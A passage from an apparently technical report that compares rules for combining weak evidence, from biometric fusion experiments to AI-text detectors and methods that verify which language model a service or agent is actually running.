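The verifier can also average the likelihood ratios within each group and multiply the averages across groups. Vovk and Wang's results imply that the product is a valid e-value if the groups are independent, however the signals within each group are related. If the ticket seller has two passing fingerprints from one message, their likelihood ratios average about 9. Multiplying that average by the ratios for the identifier (3.2) and the attestation (80) gives about 2,280, whereas multiplying all four ratios would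 give about 20,500.

This average differs from the sum rule, which averages probabilities. It is also only a substitute for the joint likelihood ratio, as the two fingerprints with a correlation of 0.5 show.

| Result of the two fingerprints | Multiplying | Joint likelihood ratio | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 81 | 16 | 9 |
| One passes | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Both fail | 0.012 | 0.064 | 0.11 |

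Averaging understates the evidence when both fingerprints pass and overstates it when they disagree. If the seller accepts only requests with an average of at least 20, it will still accept at most 5% of false claims. But it shouldn't multiply the average by the prior odds to estimate the probability that a claim is true.

All of this depends on grouping the signals correctly, and a common source isn't always visible. On the HELM leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A verifier that grouped models by company would have put them in separate groups and multiplied their evidence as if it were independent.

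## Experiments that compare the rules on the same data

When researchers apply several rules to the same signals, the best rule varies from one experiment to the next. The product of likelihood ratios performed best in the tests by Ulery and colleagues described earlier, but a product of raw probabilities can perform worst. The ranking depends heavily on how the researchers scale the scores and set the thresholds. Most of these comparisons come from biometrics, the recognition of people by features such as their face, voice or fingerprints. In the comparisons on AI output, the task is mostly to detect whether a language model wrote a text, rather than to identify which model did.

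### Faces, voices and handwritten digits

Kittler and colleagues tested their rules on video and speech recordings of 37 people. Three programs checked each person's claimed identity, one using the frontal face, one the profile and one the voice. The profile test, for example, had 37 genuine claims and 1,332 false ones, in which each person claimed to be each of the 36 others.

| Signal or rule | Equal error rate |
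|---|---|
| Frontal face alone | 12.2% |
| Profile alone | 8.5% |
| Voice alone | 1.4% |
| Sum | 0.7% |
| Median | 1.2% |
| Product | 1.4% |
| Minimum | 4.5% |
| Maximum | 12.2% |

The product rule had the same error as the voice alone, and the sum rule had half that error. But with 37 genuine claims, rejecting one more person adds 2.7 percentage points to the false rejection rate. That is more than the gap between the sum and the product, so a repeat with 37 other people could easily rank the top three rules differently.

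The poor results of the minimum and maximum are harder to attribute to chance. The maximum did no better than the frontal face, the weakest of the three signals. This would happen if the face program usually gave the highest score, because the maximum rule would then use that score, but the paper doesn't report how often it did.

Kittler and colleagues explain that the product rule did no better than voice alone because errors in the estimated probabilities harm a product more than a sum. Shared errors are probably not the reason. The team measured correlations within each person's data and found them much weaker between face, profile and voice than inside each of the three, and concluded that conditional independence held on the whole.

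The second experiment used 2,213 handwritten digits from envelopes that the US Postal Service couldn't deliver. Four programs each gave a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, so the task is more like searching among ten candidates than checking one claim.

| Program or rule | Digits recognised correctly |
|---|---|
| Best single program | 94.8% |
| Median | 98.2% |
| Sum | 98.1% |
| Majority vote | 98.0% |
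| Maximum | 93.9% |
| Minimum | 86.0% |
| Product | 84.7% |

The median and the majority vote differ by only about five misclassified digits, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer any one of the top three rules. The product made about 300 more mistakes than the sum and did worse than any of the four programs alone.

The product rule failed because some programs gave probabilities of exactly zero. One program breaks a digit into lines, curves and loops, then looks for stored examples with the same structure. If it finds none, it gives all ten digits a probability of zero. The product is then zero for all ten, so the system can't choose any of them. Another program often gave zero to the correct digit. Kittler and colleagues list 20 of its mistakes that the sum rule corrected, and in 15 of them it gave the correct digit a probability of 0.00.

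In the first program, a zero means only that the training data contained no digit with that structure, which is much weaker evidence than an impossibility. The 84.7% therefore measures how the product rule performs when a program is falsely certain, not how it would have performed if the researchers had given zeros a measured likelihood ratio, as Fellner and colleagues did. Because of staff changes, Kittler and colleagues also couldn't check for shared errors on the digits, and they write that they could only hope the four programs were roughly independent.

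### A case where the maximum beats the sum

The maximum rule did badly in both of those experiments, but it came out ahead in almost every test in a study of fingerprint matching. Alonso-Fernandez, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues tested all eleven possible combinations of four matching programs in *Combining multiple matchers for fingerprint verification* (2022, though the journal accepted it in 2006). They used 6,750 genuine and 55,500 false comparisons from 750 fingers, a much larger sample than the one with 37 people.

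The two more accurate programs came from Halmstad University, with an equal error rate of 1.24%, and NIST, with 1.74%. The other two came from a laboratory in Madrid. One examines ridge patterns and had an error rate of about 6.4%, while the other examines minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, and had 8.68%. The table shows six of the combinations.

| Programs combined | Better or best program alone | Maximum | Sum |
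|---|---|---|---|
| Halmstad and NIST | 1.24% | 0.88% | 1.05% |
| Halmstad and Madrid ridges | 1.24% | 1.05% | 1.21% |
| Halmstad and Madrid minutiae | 1.24% | 1.11% | 3.89% |
| NIST and Madrid ridges | 1.74% | 1.38% | 1.36% |
| NIST and Madrid minutiae | 1.74% | 1.84% | 2.10% |
| All four | 1.24% | 0.78% | 1.33% |

Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues write that the maximum did best in all cases, but their figures contain one exception, NIST with Madrid ridges, where the sum was slightly better. The sum did worst when it included the weakest program, Madrid minutiae. Adding that program to Halmstad tripled the error rate, and the sum of all four programs did worse than Halmstad alone.

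This result depends on how the researchers put the four programs' scores on a common scale from 0 to 1. Halmstad's scores were already in that range. They converted the NIST and Madrid minutiae scores with tanh(s/c), which rises from 0 towards 1 as the raw score s increases. They chose the constant c for each program heuristically, so that genuine and false scores would spread evenly over the range.

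The choice of c can determine which rule performs better. A raw score of 20 becomes 0.76 if c is 20, but only 0.46 if c is 40. If another program gives the same pair of fingerprints 0.60, the maximum is the first program's score when c is 20 and the second program's when c is 40. The sum changes too. The first program's own error rate stays the same, because tanh keeps its scores in the same order. So the study shows that the maximum can beat the sum under one scaling, but another scaling might reverse the result. Converting each score to a likelihood ratio avoids this problem, because the ratio depends on how often genuine and false claims get that score, not on the score's units.

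The study also gives some support for combining signals that work in different ways. Halmstad and NIST extract and compare minutiae by very different methods, and combining them with the maximum rule gave 29% less error than Halmstad alone. NIST and Madrid minutiae both convert the image to black and white before looking for minutiae, and together they did worse than NIST alone. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that this similarity may be the reason. However, Madrid minutiae was also the least accurate program, which could also explain the result.

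### A benchmark with thresholds set in advance

An equal error rate measures what a rule could achieve with the right threshold, because researchers find that threshold from the test results. In use, a verifier has to choose the threshold beforehand. The BioSecure benchmark, run by Poh and colleagues, measured performance with thresholds set in advance. Seven teams submitted 22 systems for combining face, fingerprint and iris scores. They developed the systems on scores from 51 people and supplied a threshold. The organisers then tested the systems on 156 other people and reported the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates at each team's threshold.

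One system used a weighted average that gave more weight to matchers with lower error rates. Its average error was 50%, the same as a system that accepts everyone. Poh and colleagues calculated that with the right threshold, its error rate would have been about 4.5%. The weighted average separated genuine people from impostors quite well, but the badly chosen threshold made the system useless. The threshold made a larger difference here than the choice of rule did in any of the experiments above.

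When the systems could use all eight available scores (one from the face, one from an iris and six from fingers), these three did best:

- GET-1, from a French institute, estimates the joint distribution of all the scores for genuine people and for impostors. This amounts to using the joint likelihood ratio, as *Likelihood ratio based biometric score fusion* also proposes.
- UPM, from Madrid, first converts each score to a log-likelihood ratio.
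- UniS qfuse, from the University of Surrey, uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that a claim is genuine from the scores and from measures of image quality.

All three learned from the development data how strongly a given score counts as evidence. The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the rule UPM then applied to its log-likelihood ratios: the maximum in one place and a sum, which would be the product rule, in another.

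The Surrey team also submitted a rule that combines averaging and multiplying. It averages the scores from high-quality images, averages those from low-quality images, and multiplies the two averages. The team reasoned that scores of similar quality tend to agree, which suggests dependence, while scores of different quality tend to disagree, which suggests independence. The rule resembles the earlier advice to average related signals before multiplying across groups, but it groups signals by quality instead of source and uses scaled scores instead of likelihood ratios.

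Poh and colleagues don't name this rule among the best systems. One possible reason is that the scale of its output depends on image quality. If one person's scores are all 0.9 and all the images are of high quality, the result is 0.9. If a second person has the same scores but one image is of low quality, the result is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. With a threshold of 0.85, the system would accept the first person and reject the second.

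The organisers measured correlations that support grouping scores by source. For genuine claims, scores from different fingers of the same person had correlations as high as 0.6, while scores from different kinds of biometrics, such as face and iris, had correlations close to zero. For false claims, the scores showed no correlation in either case. The organisers therefore chose a joint model for their later analysis over one that treats all eight scores as independent.

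Another part of the benchmark closely parallels fingerprinting an AI agent in an unknown harness. The organisers mixed images from different devices, such as a digital camera and a webcam, without telling the systems which device had produced each image. The two best systems estimated the device from the image quality, then converted the score to suit that device. A verifier could similarly estimate the harness first, then use the reference samples for that harness. GET-1, which ranked next, ignored image quality. Some systems that used image quality ranked lower because their thresholds were wrong.

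The organisers also deleted between 10% and 40% of the scores at random to imitate failed sensors. Across these tests, the error of single matchers varied by about 6 percentage points in either direction. The error of systems with two or three sensors varied by at least 4 points, and the error of most systems that used all eight scores varied by about 1.5 points. Two systems took scores one at a time and stopped once their confidence was high enough. Their error varied by about 1 point. They were only slightly more accurate than single matchers, but they usually needed one score.

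### Votes and averages for AI-written text

Similar comparisons exist for detectors of AI-written text. These detectors test the claim that a language model wrote the text, so a false acceptance means mistaking a human's writing for a model's. Özdaş and Osmanoğlu (2026), in *DWT-Fusion*, built 60 detectors. In each one, an existing language model calculates how predictable each word or word fragment is from those before it, and the detector measures how strongly this predictability fluctuates across the text. The 60 detectors cover every combination of four language models, five mathematical filters and three ways of summarising the fluctuations.

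The researchers combined these detectors in two main ways. In hard voting, each detector votes yes or no, using a threshold chosen on calibration texts. In soft voting, the system converts each score's distance from the average calibration score to a number between 0 and 1, then averages these numbers. Each method has a weighted version, in which detectors that did better on the calibration texts count for more.

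The table gives the percentage of AI-written texts that each method detects when it may wrongly flag only a fixed share of human texts. The last column is the single detector that best ranked AI-written texts above human ones.

| Texts | Human texts wrongly flagged | Hard, equal | Hard, weighted | Soft, equal | Soft, weighted | Single detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 0.1% | 49.5 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 18.8 | 19.8 |
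| HC3 | 1% | 94.2 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 90.7 |
| HC3 | 5% | 97.9 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| M4 | 0.1% | 6.4 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 6.8 |
| M4 | 1% | 15.6 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 31.4 |
| M4 | 5% | 54.3 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MAGE | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| MAGE | 1% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| MAGE | 5% | 15.2 | 17.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 5.3 |

HC3 contains answers by humans and by ChatGPT, and all the methods do well on it at the 1% limit. On M4, which covers many subjects and languages, soft voting is clearly better at the 1% limit, but the methods hardly differ at 5%. MAGE mixes texts from many models, and at the 5% limit hard voting detects two to three times as many of its AI-written texts as soft voting does.

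At the stricter limits, every method fails on MAGE. Equal hard voting detects 1.2% of the AI-written texts, while flagging 1% of all texts at random would detect 1% of them. Combining detectors can't produce a reliable decision if hardly any of them provide useful information at this limit.

Weighting doesn't always improve detection. At the 0.1% limit, it doubles the detections on M4 for both kinds of voting, but on HC3 it reduces soft voting's detections from 48.4% to 18.8%.

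A verifier who compared the methods only by AUROC, a common summary measure, could choose the wrong one. AUROC is the probability that a random AI-written text scores higher than a random human one. Weighted hard voting has the best AUROC on all three collections (0.992, 0.848 and 0.747), but on M4 it detects 26.2% of AI-written texts at the 1% limit, compared with 32.5% for weighted soft voting. Özdaş and Osmanoğlu suggest that soft voting does better on M4 because it preserves finer differences between scores. With three equal hard votes, for example, the strictest rule is to require all three, so if more than 1% of human texts get three votes, no threshold meets the limit.

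These comparisons are less exact than they look in the table. The researchers report each method's best configuration on each collection, so a hard vote and a soft vote in the same row may combine different sets of detectors. They also used the test texts to find the thresholds for the 0.1%, 1% and 5% limits. A verifier who set the thresholds beforehand might well miss those limits, as the BioSecure teams' results suggest. All 60 detectors measure the predictability of the same text, so a writer with an unusual style could mislead most of them at once.

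### Choosing weights for models that don't exist yet

The detectors in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf, 2025) differ much more from each other. The first is a language model trained on examples of human-written and AI-written text. The second rewrites parts of a text and checks whether each change makes the text less probable, which tends to happen when AI wrote the original. The third measures five features of style and grammar, such as how varied the vocabulary and sentence lengths are.

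The system takes a weighted average of the three probabilities. The researchers tried all 231 combinations of weights that add up to 1 in steps of 0.05, and kept the one that worked best on 5,000 validation texts. The chosen weights were typically close to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15.

The search can give one detector all the weight, so on the validation texts the result can't be worse than using any one detector with the same threshold. This guarantee doesn't extend to new texts, and Kristanto and colleagues deliberately made the test texts different. They trained the system on texts from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, chose the weights using texts from GPT-3.5 and Mistral, and tested it on texts from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, as well as paraphrased AI-written texts. The system classified 94.2% of the test texts correctly, and the researchers report that it consistently beat both its individual detectors and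 a plain average of them. When a company releases a new model, a verifier likewise has to choose the weights before it has any samples from that model.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument that some weighted average of detectors will vary less than each detector alone if they use different kinds of information and aren't perfectly correlated. This is too optimistic. Suppose one detector's errors have a standard deviation of 1, another's have 2, and the correlation between them is 0.6. Moving any weight from the first detector to the second increases the variation, so it is best to use the first alone. Adding a weaker detector that uses different information reduces the variation only if the correlation is low enough.

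### Adding scores or combining p-values

Watermark detection offers a similar choice. Sander and colleagues found in *TextSeal* that combining the scores under two watermark keys, known as early fusion, worked better than Fisher's method. The following calculation shows why early fusion can work better and when it would not. It assumes that each key gives an independent score that follows a standard normal distribution if there is no watermark.

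| Evidence under the two keys | Adding the scores | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|
| p-values of 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| p-values of 0.001 and 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

Adding the scores gives a smaller p-value than Fisher's method when both keys show the same moderate amount of evidence. If only one key shows evidence, the other key's score dilutes it, and Fisher's method does better. The result in *TextSeal* is therefore good evidence for early fusion with the two keys it used, but it may not apply to a verifier with one strong test and one weak one.

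### A name, a fingerprint and a signature

None of these experiments combined a behavioural fingerprint with a cryptographic signature. They combined scores of roughly the same kind, whereas a signature either passes or fails, is almost never valid for a false claim, and is missing for many genuine agents. Scores went missing at random in the BioSecure test, but signatures go missing for particular reasons, such as a proxy removing them. The benchmark also used what Poh and colleagues call "zero-effort" impostors, ordinary people whose samples the organisers compared with someone else's. A ticket seller has to expect impostors who copy the agent's name and perhaps its behaviour.

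A direct test would need many requests whose true source is known, including genuine ones passed through proxies and false ones from people trying to deceive the seller. Without such data, the running example's invented error rates can at least show whether the choice of rule might matter for signals this different. The table compares three of the eight possible combinations of results.

| Identifier, fingerprint, attestation | Likelihood ratio | Average probability, if half of claims are true | Average probability, if 1% of claims are true |
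|---|---|---|---|
| pass, fail, pass | 28 | 0.616 | 0.160 |
| pass, pass, fail | 5.8 | 0.609 | 0.039 |
| fail, fail, pass | 0.63 | 0.385 | 0.150 |

If half of all claims are true, averaging ranks all eight combinations in the same order as the likelihood ratio, so the sum and product rules can make identical decisions. But to require a valid signature and at least one other pass, the seller would have to set the threshold for the average between 0.609 and 0.616, whereas any threshold between 5.8 and 28 would work for the likelihood ratio. A small error in one of the estimated probabilities could reverse the order of the first two rows.

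If only 1% of claims are true, averaging puts the combinations in a different order. The signature is then the only signal that can raise the probability far above 1%, so it dominates the average. A request with a valid signature but the wrong name and behaviour now ranks above an unsigned request with the right name and behaviour, although the evidence for the unsigned request is about nine times stronger.

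This could hurt a seller who will accept up to 3.5% of false claims. With the product rule, the seller can accept unsigned requests that pass both other checks, and rejects only 3.3% of genuine customers. With the average, the seller could accept those requests only by also accepting signed requests that fail both other checks, which would raise the false acceptance rate to 4%. To stay within the limit, the seller would have to rely on the signature alone and reject 20% of genuine customers.

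## Experiments that recognise a model from many responses

A customer who suspects that a supplier is serving a different model from the one it advertises can send the service hundreds of questions. Each answer is a weak signal, so the customer combines many answers of the same kind. Researchers have combined answers by averaging distances, adding log probabilities, and counting unusual answers. All three methods can recognise a model well if the service runs it the same way as when the researchers collected their reference samples. Different software, hidden instructions and updates cause more errors, and asking more questions often doesn't correct them.

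These methods suit a paying customer better than the ticket seller, who sees only a few page requests and usually can't send prompts to the model behind them.

### Averaging distances between answers

A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer every time. Otsuka and colleagues object in *AI Identity* that such nondeterministic behaviour can't serve as an identity signal. The randomness is a good reason not to rely on a single answer, but many answers can still reveal differences between models, just as a few hundred rolls make it easy to tell apart two dice that are loaded differently.

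In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) compared models by their answers to requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. The full test has ten tasks, including random letters, favourite colours and coin flips, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Bruckner put these 40 questions to 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. Most models answered each question 30 times and the expensive ones 15 times. The 326,047 answers cost about $34.

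For each question, Bruckner measures how far apart two models' answers are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let p and q be the shares of each answer from the two models, and let m be the average of p and q. Then

distance = ½ × (sum of p × log₂(p/m)) + ½ × (sum of q × log₂(q/m))

where both sums run over all the answers. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models have no answer in common. If one model always answers 42 and the other answers 42 half the time and 37 half the time, it is 0.31. The verifier averages the distances over all questions and accepts the claim if the average is below a threshold.

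Averaging also avoids the veto problem, because one question out of 40 can add at most 0.025 to the average.

Bruckner simulated true claims by comparing two halves of the same model's answers, and false claims by comparing half of one model's answers with half of another's. On a single question, the median distance was 0.075 for the same model and 0.489 for different models. This gap is the best evidence against the objection about nondeterminism.

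| Questions used | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 23.3% | 13.2% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 7.3% |

At 15 answers per question, the 16-question test needs 240 queries. Going from 16 questions to 40 adds 360 queries and lowers the error rate by only about two percentage points.

If the questions were independent, equally useful and had bell-shaped scores, eight of them would reduce the equal error rate to about 2%, and 40 would reduce it to a few in a million. The actual improvement was much slower, probably because some pairs of models resemble each other on nearly every question. An impostor that is close to the claimed model on one question will probably be close on the next. For 59.5% of the models, the most similar other model came from the same family, compared with 18.4% expected by chance.

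An error rate of 7.3% is much too high for a search. At that threshold, a verifier comparing one service with all 165 models would accept about 12 wrong ones on average. The error rate is also a best case, because both halves of each model's answers came from the same collection.

### Adding log-posteriors

A verifier can't always choose the questions. In *READER*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) identify a model from its ordinary work, where every request may be different. They collected responses from 100 models to 500 requests of the kind people send to coding agents, such as adding a shutdown procedure to a server. The method has three steps.

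1. A separate language model reads the request and the response. READER records the average of this reader's internal activity over the response, and how the activity changes from beginning to end.
2. A classifier turns these measurements into a posterior probability for each of the 100 models.
3. READER adds the logarithms of each model's probabilities over all the responses and picks the model with the highest total.

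This is the product rule, with responses in place of different kinds of signals. For K responses, Liu and colleagues give model c the score

score = (1/K) × (sum of log P(c | response)) − ((K − 1)/K) × log P(c)

The second term removes the extra copies of the prior, as in Kittler and colleagues' formula. If all the models are equally likely at the start, this term is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the choice. Adding a small constant to each probability prevents a zero from ruling out a model.

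Weak evidence accumulates quickly across independent responses. If each response makes one model 1.5 times as probable as another, 20 responses make it about 3,300 times as probable. The table shows how often READER, using Qwen3.5-9B as its reader, chose the correct model.

| Responses | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 50.4% | 79.2% | 86.5% | 90.5% | 94.2% | 96.2% |

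Doubling the number of responses from 50 to 100 raises accuracy by only two points. With 100 responses, READER made 19 mistakes in 500 decisions, and every one confused two models from the same family. So further responses are useful mainly for telling apart models within a family.

The method that is best at judging one response isn't necessarily best at combining many. A competing method that retrained a text-analysis model from the Qwen family got 55.4% right with one response, ahead of READER, but only 85.0% with 100. The paper's abstract omits this method and compares READER with weaker ones that got 33.0% and 79.0%. One possible explanation for the method's weaker result with many responses is that it sometimes gives the wrong model a very high probability. If one response makes the wrong model seem 500 times as probable as the right one, it takes 16 responses that each favour the right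 model by a ratio of 1.5 to offset that error.

READER's accuracy also depends on the new responses resembling those used for training. When Liu and colleagues cut the responses to their first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), accuracy with 100 responses fell to 50.5%, and at 32 tokens it was 15.9%. On full-length mathematical proofs, it was 33.0%.

None of these figures is a false acceptance rate, because READER always picks one of its 100 models.

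### Counting tell-tale answers

A supplier might use the advertised model for most requests and send the rest to a cheaper one. An average over all the answers can hide the few that came from the substitute. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, deal with this by counting. Their method, IRIS, asks for short random strings such as digits or coin flips, and a classifier estimates how probable it is that each string came from the claimed model. If that probability is unusually low, the answer counts as a "tell". (IRIS averages the logarithms when it suspects that the supplier replaces the model on every request.)

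Genuine answers sometimes look unusual too. If a share α of genuine answers and a share q of the substitute's answers are tells, and the supplier diverts a share ε of requests, then

share of tells = (1 − ε) × α + ε × q

Suppose that α is 5%, q is 60%, and the supplier diverts 30% of requests. The verifier should then see 21.5% tells. Solving the formula for ε gives an estimate of the diverted share:

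ε = (share of tells − α) / (q − α)

A verifier that doesn't know the substitute can set q to 100% to find the smallest share that would explain the tells, which is 17% in this example.

A binomial test then checks whether there are too many tells for an honest service. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran IRIS with 64 answers per audit. It set the threshold for a tell so that about 5% of genuine answers would exceed it, and rejected the claim if there were nine or more tells, which would happen in less than 1% of audits of an honest service. This rule would catch the supplier in the example above about 95% of the time, but only 23% of the time if the supplier diverted just 10% of requests.

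An honest service should produce nine or more tells, and so be rejected, only 0.4% of the time, but IRIS wrongly rejected four of 16 in Fang and colleagues' test. This may be partly because they set each threshold using 120 genuine answers, of which only about six lay above it. If the true share of tells is 8% instead of 5%, the rule rejects an honest service 7% of the time. Even that rate wouldn't normally produce four rejections in 16, so the models' answers may also have shifted between calibration and audit.

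Zhang and colleagues use a small pilot to decide how many questions to ask. When IRIS averages scores, the probability of ranking a genuine service and a substitute in the wrong order falls exponentially with the number of answers. They measure this probability in the pilot for up to four answers and extrapolate to larger numbers. If the error is 20% with one answer and halves with each further answer, reaching 1% takes six answers and reaching 0.1% takes nine. The extrapolation slightly underestimates the error, so IRIS uses a cautious estimate of how fast the error falls. In tests on related Qwen3 models, this method met the target error for 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when the same total number of questions was divided equally among the pairs.

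### Obscure facts, and a comparison of six methods

Fang and colleagues' own method, KBF, uses obscure questions, such as the boiling point of the chemical hexamethyldisilazane. It counts the answers that differ from the claimed model's usual answers, whether or not the usual answers are correct.

1. The verifier asks the claimed model, through a trusted service, to propose obscure facts with numerical answers.
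2. The verifier repeats each question under different settings and keeps it only if the model gives the same answer every time.
3. The verifier asks all the remaining questions again, counts the mismatches, and calculates a 99% upper limit for the model's true mismatch rate.
4. The verifier puts the same questions to the suspect service, and rejects the claim if a binomial test finds too many mismatches for that limit.

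The third step makes the verifier less likely to reject an honest service because calibration happened to underestimate the genuine model's mismatch rate. Suppose the genuine model gives inconsistent answers to two of 100 questions. Its true mismatch rate could reasonably be as high as 8.1%, so the verifier would reject a service only at 14 or more mismatches in 100.

The facts must be neither too common nor too obscure. Fang and colleagues measured this with four models. For common facts, other models matched the claimed model's answers 78% to 96% of the time. For very obscure facts, the claimed model matched its own earlier answers only 39% to 45% of the time. For facts in between, the claimed model matched its own earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time.

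Fang and colleagues then compared KBF with IRIS and four other methods:

- LLMmap sends eight fixed questions, turns the answers into a list of numbers with a trained network, and picks the nearest known model.
- Model Equality Testing (MET) collects two sets of text completions and tests whether they come from the same distribution.
- ZeroPrint measures how much a model's answers change when the wording of a prompt changes.
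- GateScope uses classifiers on answers to questions that test a model's abilities.

The first test applied each method to honest services from a pool of 16 models. The second test used five of the models under six configurations, some of which gave the model a role such as customer support, raised the randomness of its answers or inserted retrieved documents. This second test included 30 true claims and 60 false ones.

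| Method | Answers or questions per audit | First test: true claims rejected | Second test: true claims rejected | Second test: false claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | 105–681 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| IRIS | 64 | 4 of 16 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 8 | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 | 14 of 60 |
| ZeroPrint | 200 | 1 of 16 | 23 of 30 | 15 of 60 |
| MET | 250 | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
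| GateScope | 60 | 0 of 12 | not tested | not tested |

MET detected every substitute in the second test, but only because it rejected almost everything. It tests whether two sets of answers have the same distribution, and a new role or temperature (the randomness setting) changes the distribution even if the model stays the same. More data would make such a test more sensitive to these harmless changes.

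The counts also show how strong each method's verdict is as evidence. In the second test, IRIS accepted 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4. The ratio is 1.6 for LLMmap and 0.93 for ZeroPrint, so a pass from ZeroPrint provides practically no evidence about the claim.

The comparison favours KBF in several ways. Fang and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and had to adapt some of them, such as LLMmap, which normally searches for a model instead of checking a claim. KBF used many more questions than LLMmap or IRIS. It also keeps only questions whose answers stay stable when settings change, which gives it an advantage in a test that changes the settings. Its lack of errors in 16 trials is also compatible with an underlying false rejection rate of up to 17%. KBF made no errors in later tests on 28 models, but it wrongly rejected two of 80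 true claims in a separate test under other configurations. Both errors involved GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model that often gives inconsistent answers.

KBF is also better at detecting a cheaper substitute than a more expensive one. It caught all 155 substitutes from the same price class or a lower one, but missed 13 of 85 from a higher class. A stronger model often correctly answers the factual questions that a weaker one barely gets right, so their answers match.

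### Rejecting models that the verifier has never seen

KBF only checks whether a service matches one reference. A verifier that searches among many models must also detect when none of them fits. Wang and colleagues tested this with LIDAR, the method described earlier that identifies the model inside a coding agent from how it handles six small repair jobs.

When the true model was always one of 24 known models, LIDAR identified it 91% of the time in the OpenCode harness, 99% in OpenHands and 96% in mini-swe-agent. MET, the best of three rival methods in each harness, scored 77%, 81% and 67%. Many of LIDAR's features are related. For example, an agent that runs more tests is also more likely to run one after its last edit. LIDAR therefore uses repeated runs to estimate how the features vary together. Wang and colleagues found that classifiers that treat the features as independent did worse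 on the same data.

The harder test divided the 24 models into three groups. LIDAR had reference samples for 16 models. Four others served as examples of unknown models for training a detector to distinguish unknown models from known ones. The detector uses scores for how well the best reference fits and how far it is ahead of the second best. The last four models were held back for the final test, which produced LIDAR's false acceptance rate of 12% to 15% mentioned earlier. LLMmap accepted 90% to 100% of the samples from these unseen models.

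LLMmap was at a disadvantage because its detector wasn't trained on the four example unknowns. The test also used only four unseen models, too few to show how much the false acceptance rate varies between unknown models. All four had relatives among the 16, which probably made them harder to reject than a model from a new company.

### When the same model looks different

The same model can behave differently depending on the serving stack, the software and hardware a provider uses to run it. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model. The median distance within a pair was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. When the reference came from another provider, the probability that a same-model comparison gives a smaller distance than a different-model comparison fell from 97% to 88%.

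Ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of different models. This doesn't support Bruckner's conclusion that these providers' versions differ more than two distinct models typically do, because the typical distance between distinct models is the median, 0.463. For example, GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and on OpenAI's own service were 0.392 apart, which is more than the closest 5% but less than the median.

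A model's factual answers seem to depend less on the provider than its random choices do. Fang and colleagues sent the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 through five routes. KBF accepted all five, but IRIS rejected the one through Amazon Bedrock. KBF also accepted nine services that ran GLM-4.7 or DeepSeek-V3.2 in compressed form, which saves memory but slightly changes the model's calculations.

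Hidden instructions are another cause of failure. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) point out in *AdaptPrint* that a medical assistant may refuse to answer a question about code, and that a long hidden instruction can influence an answer more than the question does. Their method generates questions on the service's subject, then works from the replies, for instance by having each candidate model continue a reply and comparing the results. With 27 candidate models and 18 hidden instructions, it identified the right model 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points more than the comparison method.

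Reference answers go out of date when models are updated. Fang and colleagues retested their 16 models against the original answers and found no significant change in the first seven weeks. After nine weeks, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's mismatch rate had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, enough for KBF to reject the genuine model. After six months, 10 of 11 models still passed, but GLM-5's rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. A verifier can guard against this by retesting the trusted service before accusing anyone, provided that service has received the same update.

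A long conversation history written by another model could also cause errors. If the supplier switches models after 50 turns, the second model reads everything the first one wrote and may continue in the same style, so its answers could be mistaken for the first model's. These experiments avoid the problem because IRIS sends separate requests, LIDAR starts a new session for each job, and the requests in Liu and colleagues' collection are independent of each other. Their error rates therefore don't apply to a model that takes over halfway through a conversation.

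### When more responses stop helping

The gains from extra responses depend on how much the responses share their errors. If n responses are equally reliable and every pair has the same correlation ρ for a given claim, averaging them is only as good as averaging this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.05, 100 responses carry as much information as about 17 independent ones, and 1,000 carry as much as fewer than 20. A verifier who applies the product rule to all 1,000 would be far too confident.

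Sometimes the repetition is easy to see. At a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose its most probable answer, 90% of Bruckner's questions got the same answer every time from the same provider. Repeating such a question gives the verifier no new evidence, so it needs a different question. The same problem would arise if a provider stored an answer and sent it again, although Bruckner checked for this and found no sign of it.

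In other cases the dependence is less obvious. KBF sends its questions in batches of ten, so one misunderstanding can affect several answers. If answers in the same batch had a correlation of 0.1, 300 questions would provide about as much evidence as 158 independent ones. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their binomial test assumes independence, but when they look for partial diversion, they treat each batch as one observation. Zhang and colleagues likewise add up evidence over separate queries rather than within one long response.

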